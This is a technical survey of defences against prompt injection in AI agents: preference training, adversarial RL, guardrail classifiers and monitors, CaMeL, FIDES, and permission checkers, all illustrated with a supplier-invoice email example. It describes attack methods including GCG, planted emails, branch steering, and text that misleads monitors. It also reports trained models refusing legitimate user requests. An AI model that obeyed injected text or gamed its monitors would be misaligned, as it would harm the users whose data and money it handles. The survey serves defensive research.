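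After training, attacks written by hand succeeded at most 2% of the time on the two models tested, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. Automated attacks succeeded more often. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the model's internal calculations to search for a string of characters that triggers the attacker's chosen output. Its success rate against Llama-7B fell from 97% to 58%. The success rate of attacks written by another language model fell from 97% to 9% on Llama-7B, but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral-7B.

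The training examples may explain the gap. The borrowed instructions were unrelated to the surrounding task, while 68% of the attacks written by the language model were closely related to it. StruQ models may have learned partly to ignore text that changes the subject, a surface cue an attacker can avoid.

### SecAlign and preference pairs

StruQ's training shows the model only the right answer. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that this is not enough, because a language model can write an enormous number of different replies, and making one good reply more likely may barely affect the probability of the reply that obeys the attacker. In a classifier with two labels, by contrast, making the right label more likely always makes the wrong one less likely.

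SecAlign therefore shows the model both replies and trains it to prefer one, a method known as preference optimisation. One of its training pairs looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trusted instruction | Write a Python function for the task provided |
| Data, with the injection at the end | A request to determine whether a number is prime, then a question about whether dinosaurs exist |
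| Preferred reply | A function that tests for prime numbers |
| Rejected reply | A statement that dinosaurs are extinct |

The harmless question about dinosaurs stands for any instruction that appears in the wrong place. It comes from another example in the same public dataset, and that example's correct answer becomes the rejected reply here, so a short program can assemble thousands of pairs without anyone writing attacks or judging answers.

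For each pair, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

- *x* is the whole input, including the injection.
- *y*⁺ is the preferred reply, and *y*⁻ is the rejected one.
- π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training assigns to reply *y* after reading *x*.
- π₀(*y* | *x*) is the same probability in a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
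- β is a constant that sets how strongly the loss responds to a change from the frozen copy. SecAlign uses 0.1.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the start the two copies are identical, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. The loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the prime-number function is as likely as before, but the dinosaur reply's log probability has fallen by 50. The expression inside σ is now 0 − 0.1 × (−50) = 5, and the loss drops to about 0.007. Chen and colleagues found that the gap widened in this way, with rejected replies becoming far less likely and preferred ones hardly changing.

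They then attacked two models already trained to follow instructions, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct. The strongest automated attacks succeeded in 89% and 97% of test cases on the original models, 27% and 45% after StruQ, and 1% and 8% after SecAlign. The general quality of the models' writing did not suffer. In these tests, the injected instruction was only to print a fixed phrase, and the models were not using tools.

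### A shortcut and its repair in Meta-SecAlign

Tests on agents revealed that SecAlign had unintentionally taught models to ignore the last instruction in their input, whoever had written it. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that the original training always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so a model could do well by ignoring whatever came last. Before an agent has read anything untrusted, the last instruction is the user's own request. The trained model therefore scored well on security partly because it failed to do what users asked. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and the model returned an empty reply.

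Meta-SecAlign makes two changes to the training data. About half of the injections now come at the start of the untrusted text, so the model can no longer identify them by position. The preferred and rejected replies come from an earlier version of the model instead of an outdated dataset, so that training changes how the model treats injections without changing its style. Untrusted text also gets a separate "input" role alongside the system and user roles. As in StruQ, the surrounding software must prevent that text from escaping its role.

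This recipe reduced the attack success rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on AgentDojo from 14.7% to 1.9%, and the model kept its ability to complete tasks. There is also evidence that the model learned to do more than ignore anything phrased as a command. When asked to paraphrase imperative sentences without carrying them out, it succeeded 79% of the time, up from 20% before training.

The researchers do not claim to have solved prompt injection. They assume that the application can separate trusted text from untrusted text, and they have not tested attacks that spread instructions over several messages. GCG, an attack with full access to the model, still succeeded in 47% of cases.

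### Training against an attacker that learns

SecAlign prepares all its attacks before training begins. In principle, a developer would do better to repeatedly find the attack that works best against the current model and train on it. Chen and colleagues considered this too slow, since GCG can take more than half an hour to find an attack for a single example. More recent work uses another language model to find attacks.

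OpenAI's IH-Challenge trains models to resist manipulation using simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or replying only in a certain format. An attacker model without safety guardrails receives the rule that the defending model must follow. It writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the defender break the rule, tests it on the defender and revises it based on the result until its budget runs out. The defender then produces several replies to the final message, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A short Python program scores the replies. Guo and colleagues chose tasks simple enough for code to score because a model acting as judge can reward the wrong behaviour.

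A model could learn to resist manipulation by refusing everything that mentions a password. To prevent this, the researchers added tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and a refusal counts as a failure. Removing those tasks raised the average robustness score from 94.1% to 95.7% but lowered helpfulness on safety-related conversations from 77% to 61%, so a comparison based on robustness alone would favor the less helpful model.

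The full training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its robustness on a fixed internal set of injections against agents from 44% to 100%. The perfect score mostly shows that the fixed set has become too easy, and people who could keep revising their attacks still broke the trained model on about 12% of tasks.

OpenAI applies a similar method to the agent in its Atlas browser, where attacks can be much more elaborate. It used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to make the agent do things such as send emails or move money. The attacker can test an attack in a simulator before choosing it, and can read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which outsiders cannot see. OpenAI says the attacker found ways to lead the agent through harmful sequences of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked for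 an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that currently succeed. It released one such version to all Atlas users in December 2025, but its post doesn't give attack success rates from before and after. Anthropic describes a comparable method for Claude, in which the model is shown prompt injections in simulated web pages during reinforcement learning and rewarded for identifying them and refusing to comply.

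With either method, the model might learn one attacker's habits instead of learning to recognise manipulation in general. A developer can reduce this risk by asking for varied attacks, as Guo and colleagues did, and by testing on attacks from other sources. The risk is still difficult to rule out, because nobody has a complete list of the attacks that others might invent.

### Guardrail classifiers

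Developers also train separate models to detect attacks that might succeed against the main model. These guardrail classifiers can inspect what the agent reads, what it computes internally, or what it is about to do.

Anthropic's browser extension runs classifiers on all untrusted content before Claude uses it. They look for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons, and the system adjusts Claude's behaviour when they flag something. A classifier trained to separate known attacks from ordinary pages can easily learn surface cues, such as urgent wording or white text on a white background. It can then miss a politely worded attack or flag a web page that only discusses prompt injection.

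Anthropic's own tests suggest that such classifiers can still help considerably. The company gave its own automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and measured the share of attacks that worked. Against Claude Opus 4.5, which it has since replaced, the rate was 8.0% with no extra safeguards, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The improved safeguards thus stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 without the extra safeguards made less difference, lowering the rate from 13.8% to 8.0%.

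While a language model reads, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which represent the text so far. A developer can record them before and after the model reads an email and train a small classifier on the difference. Abdelnabi and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, use these changes to detect when a model has drifted from its task. This approach is attractive because attacks with different wording may have a similar effect inside the model. However, the classifier could learn the topic or style of its training examples rather than signs of drift. It would also miss an email that gives false information without changing the task.

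**Actions.** A monitor can instead judge what the agent has produced. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, a second copy of the trained model read the conversation and the reply, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the reply followed the hierarchy. With this monitor, human attackers succeeded on about 7% of tasks, down from about 12%. On fixed tests, however, adding such safeguards to the trained model brought little extra robustness and a larger loss of capability.

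A monitor that checks an agent's actions only has to detect that an action departs from what the user asked for; it does not have to recognise the attack. But if the monitor reads the whole conversation, the attacker's text that misled the agent may mislead it too. The risk is greatest when the agent and the monitor are copies of the same model.

### The supplier emails with a trained model

Suppose the firm's owner runs the email assistant on a model trained by all these methods and gives it full access to the mailbox and bank account, with no approval prompts.

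The first email is from a stranger and tells the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. The instruction resembles examples from the model's training, has nothing to do with the owner's request, and comes from the lowest-ranked source. An input classifier would probably flag it too. The assistant ignores the instruction and carries on with the invoices. For this email, it has all three properties at once, which is what supporters of training want.

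The next email is a real invoice that asks the firm to quote a reference number when it pays. A well-trained assistant includes the number, but one that has learned to ignore every instruction in an email leaves it out, so the supplier cannot match the payment to the invoice.

Each SecAlign training pair contains a stray instruction that competes with the user's, but an email with a forged invoice listing a thief's account number contains no such instruction. A bookkeeper trained to spot fraud would notice the new account number and call the supplier on a number the firm already had. A developer could reward a model for similar caution, but this would require teaching it how invoice fraud works, which it would not learn from training to prioritize instructions by role. The model would also need access to reliable records, and it would sometimes delay payments to real suppliers that had changed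 banks.

### A lower probability of failure without a guarantee

Training changes how likely a model is to produce each reply, but it doesn't make any reply impossible. SecAlign's loss, for example, approaches zero as the rejected reply becomes less likely, but never reaches zero while that reply has any probability. The probability can become negligible for inputs in the training set. The larger problem is all the other inputs, since an attacker can write an email unlike anything the model has seen. Training against an attacker that learns covers more of these inputs than training on a prepared list of attacks, but only those the attacker can find within its budget.

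Supporters of training mostly accept this. OpenAI says that prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult and is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", much like scams aimed at people. It argues that a company can keep ahead of attackers because it has more computing power than most of them, can read its models' private reasoning, and can train on a new attack before anyone uses it. Each round of training should make attacks harder to find and more expensive. People trust colleagues who could be deceived, so an agent that is deceived rarely enough might deserve the same trust.

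The comparison with colleagues has limits. If an attacker's success rate drops from 8.0% to 1.4%, each success takes nearly six times as many attempts, which matters little when each attempt is a free email. The drop matters more if failed attempts expose the attacker, and Anthropic monitors its production traffic to block attacks. Copies of a model also share their weaknesses, so an attack that works on one customer's agent may work on every customer's agent until the company retrains the model, whereas a trick that fools one bookkeeper may not fool another. Sharing a model also helps the defence, since one update can protect every customer.

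OpenAI still advises Atlas users on how to limit the harm from a failure. It recommends browsing while logged out, giving the agent narrow instructions, and checking carefully when the agent asks them to confirm an email or a purchase. A user who followed this advice would give up some of the capability and autonomy that training is supposed to preserve.

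## The view that system design can contain a manipulated model

Training makes a model less likely to obey a hostile email, but the model may still obey one. A third group of researchers therefore designs the rest of the system so that a manipulated model cannot do what the attacker wants.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) believe that careful system design may keep an agent secure even when the model inside it is vulnerable. They prefer this approach because computer vision researchers have tried for over a decade to make models resist deliberately altered images without solving the problem, and because a model that can write any text is extremely hard to protect.

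Meta's Rule of Two also limits the damage a fooled model can do, but it does so by denying the whole agent one of three abilities: working with untrusted content, working with private data, or acting on the outside world. The designs described here let the agent keep all three by dividing it into parts. One part reads untrusted content, another decides which tools to call, and ordinary code controls what passes between them.

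### Two models and a controller

The later designs build on a blog post from April 2023. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into three components:

- The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. It never sees untrusted text.
- The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The developer expects that it could go wrong at any moment.
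- The controller is ordinary software. It runs the tools, stores their results in named variables, and gives the contents to the quarantined model when the privileged model asks for this.

For example, a user might ask for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model outputs an instruction for the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1. It then outputs an instruction to summarize $VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as $VAR2. The privileged model then outputs an instruction for the controller to show $VAR2 to the user. The privileged model handles only the names of the variables, so an instruction in the email can corrupt the summary but cannot reach a model that has tools.

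The one exception is when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker might also use the summary to persuade the user to copy private data into the attacker's website.

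An attacker can also exploit the pattern by changing the data passed to a tool. If the user asks the assistant to send a document to the address given in an email, the privileged model will call the email tool with a variable as the recipient. The email could make the quarantined model put the attacker's address in that variable. The assistant would then carry out the steps the user asked for but send the document to the attacker.

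### CaMeL's program, interpreter and policies

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, adds protection for the values in those variables. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a Python program for the whole task before any tool has returned anything.
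2. A custom interpreter runs the program. It keeps tool results in the program's variables, where the privileged model cannot see them.
3. When the program needs something from free text, such as the total on an invoice, it calls a quarantined model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to each value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions.
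5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a security policy. The policy is ordinary code that examines the arguments and their labels, then permits or refuses the call.

CaMeL uses the computer security term "capabilities" for these labels, a sense unrelated to how many tasks an agent can complete. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who alters a recipient's address in a retrieved document. The program still runs as written, but the policy can block it from sending private data to an address that came from that document.

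The privileged model also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, because it has to write code to parse those results without seeing them. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added the format to every tool description in their tests, as the original CaMeL researchers had. A developer has to do this only once for each set of tools.

### The supplier emails as a program

For the firm owner's request to answer the day's supplier emails and pay the invoices that are due, the privileged model might write this program:

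```python
for email in get_emails(folder="Suppliers", date=today()):
    invoice = ask_quarantined("Extract the invoice", email, Invoice)
    if invoice.due_date <= today():
        pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.total)
    reply = ask_quarantined("Draft a short reply", email, str)
    send_email(to=email.sender, body=reply)
```

Here `Invoice` is a format with fields for the supplier's name, the due date, the total and the account number. Suppose that one of the emails contains the forged invoice with the thief's account number. As the program runs, the interpreter attaches these labels:

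| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `today()` | The firm's own system | Anyone |
| `email` | Whoever sent the email | The owner and the sender |
| `invoice.account` and `invoice.total` | The email, through the quarantined model | The owner and the sender |
| `reply` | The email, through the quarantined model | The owner and the sender |

The account number remains linked to the email after the quarantined model extracts it. Suppose the firm's policy for `pay` allows account numbers only from the owner or the firm's supplier records. When the program reaches `pay`, the interpreter finds that the number came from an email and blocks the call. The developer can choose whether the assistant then skips the invoice or asks the owner to confirm the account. In either case, the interpreter stops the payment without the model or the owner having to recognise the email as fraudulent.

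The policy would also refuse every honest invoice, because this program always takes the account number from the email. The privileged model could write a better version of the payment step:

```python
account = supplier_records(invoice.supplier).account
pay(account=account, amount=invoice.total)
```

The number now comes from the firm's records, although the email still determines which record the program looks up. If the policy allows this, the assistant can pay accounts on file unattended, as under the milder version of Meta's rule. Under that version the firm could still overpay a real supplier, so a careful developer would also check the total against the firm's orders. Some researchers would make such rules the agent's main defence, however its models are designed.

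The list of permitted readers protects the replies. If the program also had the quarantined model read a contract with another supplier, only people allowed to read both the email and the contract could read the resulting draft. The email's sender would not be allowed to read the contract, so the policy would block the reply.

### What the program protects and what it leaves open

Peters-Gill and colleagues call CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. An agent has this property if it can make only the sequences of tool calls that a plan allows, and the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. The program above has no step for forwarding anything, so an email that tells the assistant to forward the whole mailbox has no effect on it, however the attacker words the email and however many times they try. This is a stronger kind of claim than a low attack success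 rate, but it depends on the interpreter working correctly and on the user's request being trustworthy. If an owner pastes a stranger's text into the request, the privileged model receives that text.

Untrusted data can still determine which of the planned steps the program takes. The thief can put a past date on the invoice so that the program goes on to the payment step. Researchers call this branch steering, and it does not violate control-flow integrity because the payment was already in the program.

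False values can also mislead the agent or its user without changing the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a second recipient, but it can change the text of the email however the attacker likes. Policies can restrict where a value goes but cannot determine whether it is true. The fixed program also ignores genuine information that should change the plan, such as a supplier's warning that someone has broken into its mailbox.

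*CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's policies for checking each action separately. For example, a policy that allows any payment below £500 would allow a hundred such payments in a row unless the developer added a way to track the total.

The existing software has gaps too. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a critique by Garby, Gordon and Sands, who found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependency that runs through a condition. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to false, then to true only if an email mentions a deadline. If the email mentions none, the program skips the second assignment, and `urgent` keeps its trusted label even though its value depends on the email's contents. Garby and colleagues also point out that CaMeL retries failed programs, and that the pattern of failures can leak information.

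### How FIDES labels and combines data

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a method from the 1970s for deciding where data may go by tracking its source and secrecy. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft apply the method in FIDES, a system whose agent chooses its tool calls one at a time and does not need a complete program at the start.

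FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The confidentiality label can be simply public or secret, or it can list the people who may read the data. If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, the new label is the join of the old ones, written with the symbol ⊔:

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

For integrity, T ⊔ U = U, so anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. For confidentiality, the join keeps only the readers that both lists have in common:

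{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A model's output is given the join of the labels on everything in its input, because there is no precise way to tell which parts of the input influenced the output. Once an ordinary agent reads a supplier's email, everything it writes afterwards is labeled untrusted.

FIDES checks these labels before each tool call, using two basic policies. The first permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if both the decision to take it and its arguments are trusted. The second permits the agent to send data only if every recipient may read that data. Under the second policy alone, an attacker could still use prompt injection to make the agent send an email, but the email could not take private data to anyone without permission to read it. Developers can relax the first policy for particular arguments, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing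 untrusted text in the body of a message.

FIDES keeps the agent useful by hiding a tool result in a variable whenever reading it would make the conversation less trusted or more secret. The planning model sees the variable's name and can pass the variable to another tool or to a quarantined model. Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, it can also read the variable's contents, but the conversation then takes on their label, and the policies may block later actions.

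The planning model can receive short answers from the quarantined model in a restricted format, such as a yes or no to whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker might reverse that answer but could not fit an instruction into it. FIDES includes an answer's type in the answer's label, so a developer can write a policy that lets the agent act after reading a yes or no from an untrusted source, but not after reading free text.

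These guarantees cover direct flows of data, so an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent calls, in what order and when. The guarantees also depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues assumed that an email's sender and recipients were its only permitted readers, even though somebody might have shared the email more widely.

### FIDES in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They used the benchmark's strongest standard attack and did not design new attacks against FIDES. The counts of successful attacks below exclude cases they thought the benchmark had scored wrongly. The other columns show the percentage of user tasks completed without an attack.

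| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policies stopped every attack that violated them, with or without FIDES. FIDES let the agent complete some of the tasks that the policies had otherwise blocked. Its reported 8% advantage is over a basic agent that also enforced the policies. The average across the four settings fell from about 84% for the unprotected agent to 50%.

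A better model recovers part of that loss. GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or called unnecessary tools. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the basic agent with policies grew to 16%. With the policy checks turned off, FIDES was only 6.3% behind the basic agent on o1, so a capable model could handle the hidden variables fairly well.

Some of the loss comes from the nature of the tasks. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls works whatever the tools return, and data-dependent if the agent must read a result before choosing its next step. Only 5% of the workspace tasks were data-dependent, compared with about 44% of the banking tasks. In many of these, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocked the resulting payments, as its designers intended, because the file was untrusted.

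When handling supplier emails, the owner's assistant can plan the payment of due invoices in advance, since every invoice needs the same steps. It cannot fully plan the replies, because one supplier may want a signed form and another a new delivery date. With isolation, the assistant can do most of the payment work unattended, but it probably has to leave some of the replies to the owner.

### Counting the approvals that labels save

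Several of the same Microsoft researchers later argued that the number of completed tasks is an incomplete measure. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent without labels usually asks a person before every consequential action, while an agent with labels needs to ask only when an action fails a policy check.

They propose two measures. The first counts the human interventions an agent needs on the tasks it completes. The second is the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* interventions each, so *k* = 0 gives the share it can finish alone. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because those comparisons allowed the protected agent no help but compared its score with that of an unprotected agent that would need a person's approval to be safe. On AgentDojo, basic labelling reduced interventions by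 a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

Their agent, Prudentia, adds knowledge of the labels and policies to FIDES. It can avoid opening a variable if doing so would block a later step, and it can ask a person to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once, whereas FIDES might require ten approvals. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without intervention than FIDES and reduced interventions by a factor of up to 1.9.

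Both measures come from runs with no attack, and they assume that a person would approve every necessary action. Endorsement also concentrates the risk in one decision. If the user overlooks one hostile item in the list, the agent will treat that item as trusted along with the other nine.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. They suggest building agents for particular jobs, on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. They describe six design patterns that apply this principle to different degrees.

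| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model may not see the results of the actions it chooses | Very little through tool results, because the model never reads them |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool results may not change the planned list of tool calls | Change what the calls contain, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model reading one document may not use harmful tools or pass unchecked text to the next stage | Have that one document sorted wrongly |
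| Dual LLM | The model with tools may not read untrusted text | Put false values in the variables |
| Code-then-execute | Untrusted text may not change the program | Put false values in the data the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The user's wording may not remain in the input when the model writes its answer | Influence any tool call made before the wording is gone |

CaMeL is an example of code-then-execute. Context-minimisation mainly defends against users, such as a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The system turns the customer's message into a database query, then deletes the message before the model writes a price quote from the results.

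The researchers illustrate map-reduce with a task similar to the owner's, in which an agent finds this month's invoices among many files and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can manipulate the model reading it into labeling it an invoice, but the attacker could have achieved the same result by supplying a real invoice.

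Stricter patterns let the agent do less. An action-selector could translate the owner's words into one of several fixed commands, but it could not read an email and decide how to answer. In their ten case studies, the researchers match plan-then-execute, Dual LLM and code-then-execute to an email and calendar assistant. For a software engineering agent, they list only Dual LLM. They also recommend general precautions, such as sandboxes, for every agent.

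### Planning for a screen the model cannot see

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies CaMeL to computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. These agents seem a poor fit for this approach because they normally look at the screen again before every action. In the paper's system, CaMeL-NOVA, the privileged model writes a complete plan without seeing the screen, with branches for the situations it predicts the agent will meet.

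At each branch, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. A second quarantined call compares the description with a prediction in the plan, such as that a cookie notice is visible, and returns true or false. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. If a step requires clicking a button, the vision model supplies the coordinates, but the decision to click is already in the plan.

These plans contain 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches in the plans for AgentDojo. Roughly half of the plan goes unused in any one run.

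The researchers tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice, and report that CaMeL-NOVA keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. This figure is based on 109 tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete. The protected agent completed 62 of them when allowed up to five attempts per task, but only 31 (28%) on its first attempt. Matching the five-attempt result in practice would require a way to identify the successful attempt, and on a real computer a failed attempt might already have changed files or sent messages.

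Counting only first attempts, the small open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored about 22% on the full benchmark with protection, slightly below its 24.4% without it. Foerster and colleagues report a 19% relative improvement, based on a protected score of 29.0% that allows three attempts per task. They conclude that the planning model matters more than the model that looks at the screen, so these scores may rise as planning improves.

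CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES completed a similar share of tasks but used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the whole history to the planning model again at every step.

Policies are harder to write for clicks on a screen. A tool named `send_email` has a clear purpose, but a click at a given position might close a window or delete a file. The researchers therefore tested the design without policies, which left it exposed to branch steering. In one attack, they placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step to close cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website.

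They then tried two extra checks. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped the attack in simple advertisements but not in more elaborate ones. Asking a second model to confirm the first model's answer could not separate fake notices from real ones without blocking too many legitimate clicks. A further attack, which altered the pixels of an advertisement, got past both checks.

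### When one agent instructs another

Developers increasingly divide work among several agents, one of which gives tasks to the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that such a system can fail even if CaMeL protects every agent in it. In the system they built, a coordinating agent could call one agent that read a database and another that sent messages. All three used GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

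The database agent and the coordinator followed their original programs. The coordinator then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the third agent. That agent treated the message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the instruction and wrote a program that included the extra email. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

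Multi-CaMeL lets agents communicate through two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter ensures that nothing in it depends on a tool's output. The other carries data in variables that keep their labels, and the receiving agent's privileged model cannot see the variables' contents.

The researchers tested both versions on AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents, using five models, 949 test cases per model and no security policies. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from two older models. The rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% and then to zero for GPT-4.1, and from 24.6% to 0.4% and then to zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. That result supports the case for training, but the attacks were the benchmark's standard ones, and the researchers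 warn against taking the result as evidence of general robustness.

On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the program could not add a step after seeing an unexpected result. In some cases, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one, and the program continued as if it had received the requested data.

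Shumailov helped design CaMeL and is an author of both this study and the one on computer use, so neither study is an independent test of the design.

Most well-known commercial agents instead ask a person to confirm consequential actions. In February 2026 Kolluri and colleagues named OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use tool and GitHub Copilot as agents that do this. GitHub Copilot Chat in Microsoft's code editor, for example, runs read-only tools without asking but requires approval for the others. Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, these agents can change their plans after reading something new. But their users have to judge whether an action came from their own request or from something the agent read.

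## The view that every action should need a machine-checked permission

A fourth group of researchers wants to let the model propose any action but have ordinary code outside the model decide whether it happens. A bank's software works this way when it refuses a transfer above a clerk's limit, even if someone has persuaded the clerk to try it. With this check, the agent can use all its tools and work unattended, within limits that no email can change.

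Bhattarai and Vu (2026) defend the strongest form of this view in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. They argue that better training cannot settle what an agent is permitted to do, because permission depends on who is asking and in what setting, and the text of a request does not prove either. Even a perfectly aligned model cannot verify where a sentence in its input came from. They therefore treat the model as an untrusted component. It proposes an action from a fixed list, a checker that contains no language model allows or denies the action, and a trusted program carries it out if it is allowed.

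Bhattarai and Vu's central theorem is that if a system separates commands from data only by learning from content, some hostile text will have a non-zero probability of being treated as a command. The proof is a sketch and largely assumes that an attacker can always find such text. They claim only that training cannot provide a guarantee, not that it is useless or that every agent will fall to an attack. The checker's guarantee does not depend on the theorem. If the checker works correctly and every action has to pass through it, no forbidden action can happen, whatever the model outputs.

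That guarantee covers only authorisation, so an agent with permission to send emails can still send a harmful one. The paper sets targets for such a system, including wrongly blocking fewer than 5% of legitimate actions and losing less than 10% of completed tasks, but it reports no tests.

### Least privilege, default denial and separate credentials

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. An agent's job changes with every request. An assistant that is summarising the day's emails doesn't need to send any, so for that task the email-sending tool is useful only to an attacker.

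Default denial forbids any action the rules do not mention, so a gap in the rules usually leaves a task unfinished rather than allowing a theft. A developer who instead lists the dangerous actions has to think of all of them, because an attacker needs only one that is missing.

Separate credentials apply the same idea to accounts. If every employee of a firm uses one assistant with the owner's bank login, a junior employee can reach everything the owner can, and so can an attacker who sends that employee an email. The assistant should have no more rights than the person making the request, and preferably fewer. The owner could give it a login that can pay existing suppliers but cannot add new ones. The bank would then enforce the limit even if the firm's own software failed. Separate credentials do not stop an attack that needs only the rights the assistant is supposed to have.

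### Writing and enforcing a permission policy

Agents affect the outside world through tool calls. Each call consists of a tool name and a set of arguments, so code can check it without understanding the text that led to it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy as a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to a named tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Before each call, the software applies the "forbid" rules for that tool, then the "allow" rules. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. A rule can also specify whether, after a refusal, the software stops the agent, asks the user, or returns an explanation so that the agent can try another way.

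For the firm owner's assistant, a short policy might look like this:

```
allow  read_email   if folder == "Suppliers"
allow  pay          if account in PAYEES and amount <= 2000
ask    pay          if account in PAYEES and amount > 2000
allow  send_email   if domain(to) in SUPPLIER_DOMAINS
deny   everything else
```

`PAYEES` is the list of account numbers in the firm's own records, which the assistant cannot edit. Suppose a paper supplier sends an honest invoice for £840. The assistant proposes to pay £840 to the account on the invoice. The account is on the list and the amount is below the limit, so the payment goes through without anyone's approval.

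The assistant next receives a forged invoice in the same supplier's name, also for £840 but with a thief's account number. It accepts the invoice as genuine and proposes the payment. Neither `pay` rule matches, so the last line blocks the call. The same line would also block the payment if the supplier had really changed banks.

The policy also has gaps. As with CaMeL's policies, a forged invoice that used the supplier's real account number and stayed under the limit would pass, and so would a series of such invoices. The email rule restricts who receives a message but not what it contains, so the assistant could still send one supplier's prices to another. If any supplier uses a public email service, adding the service's domain to the list would let the assistant write to anyone with an address there.

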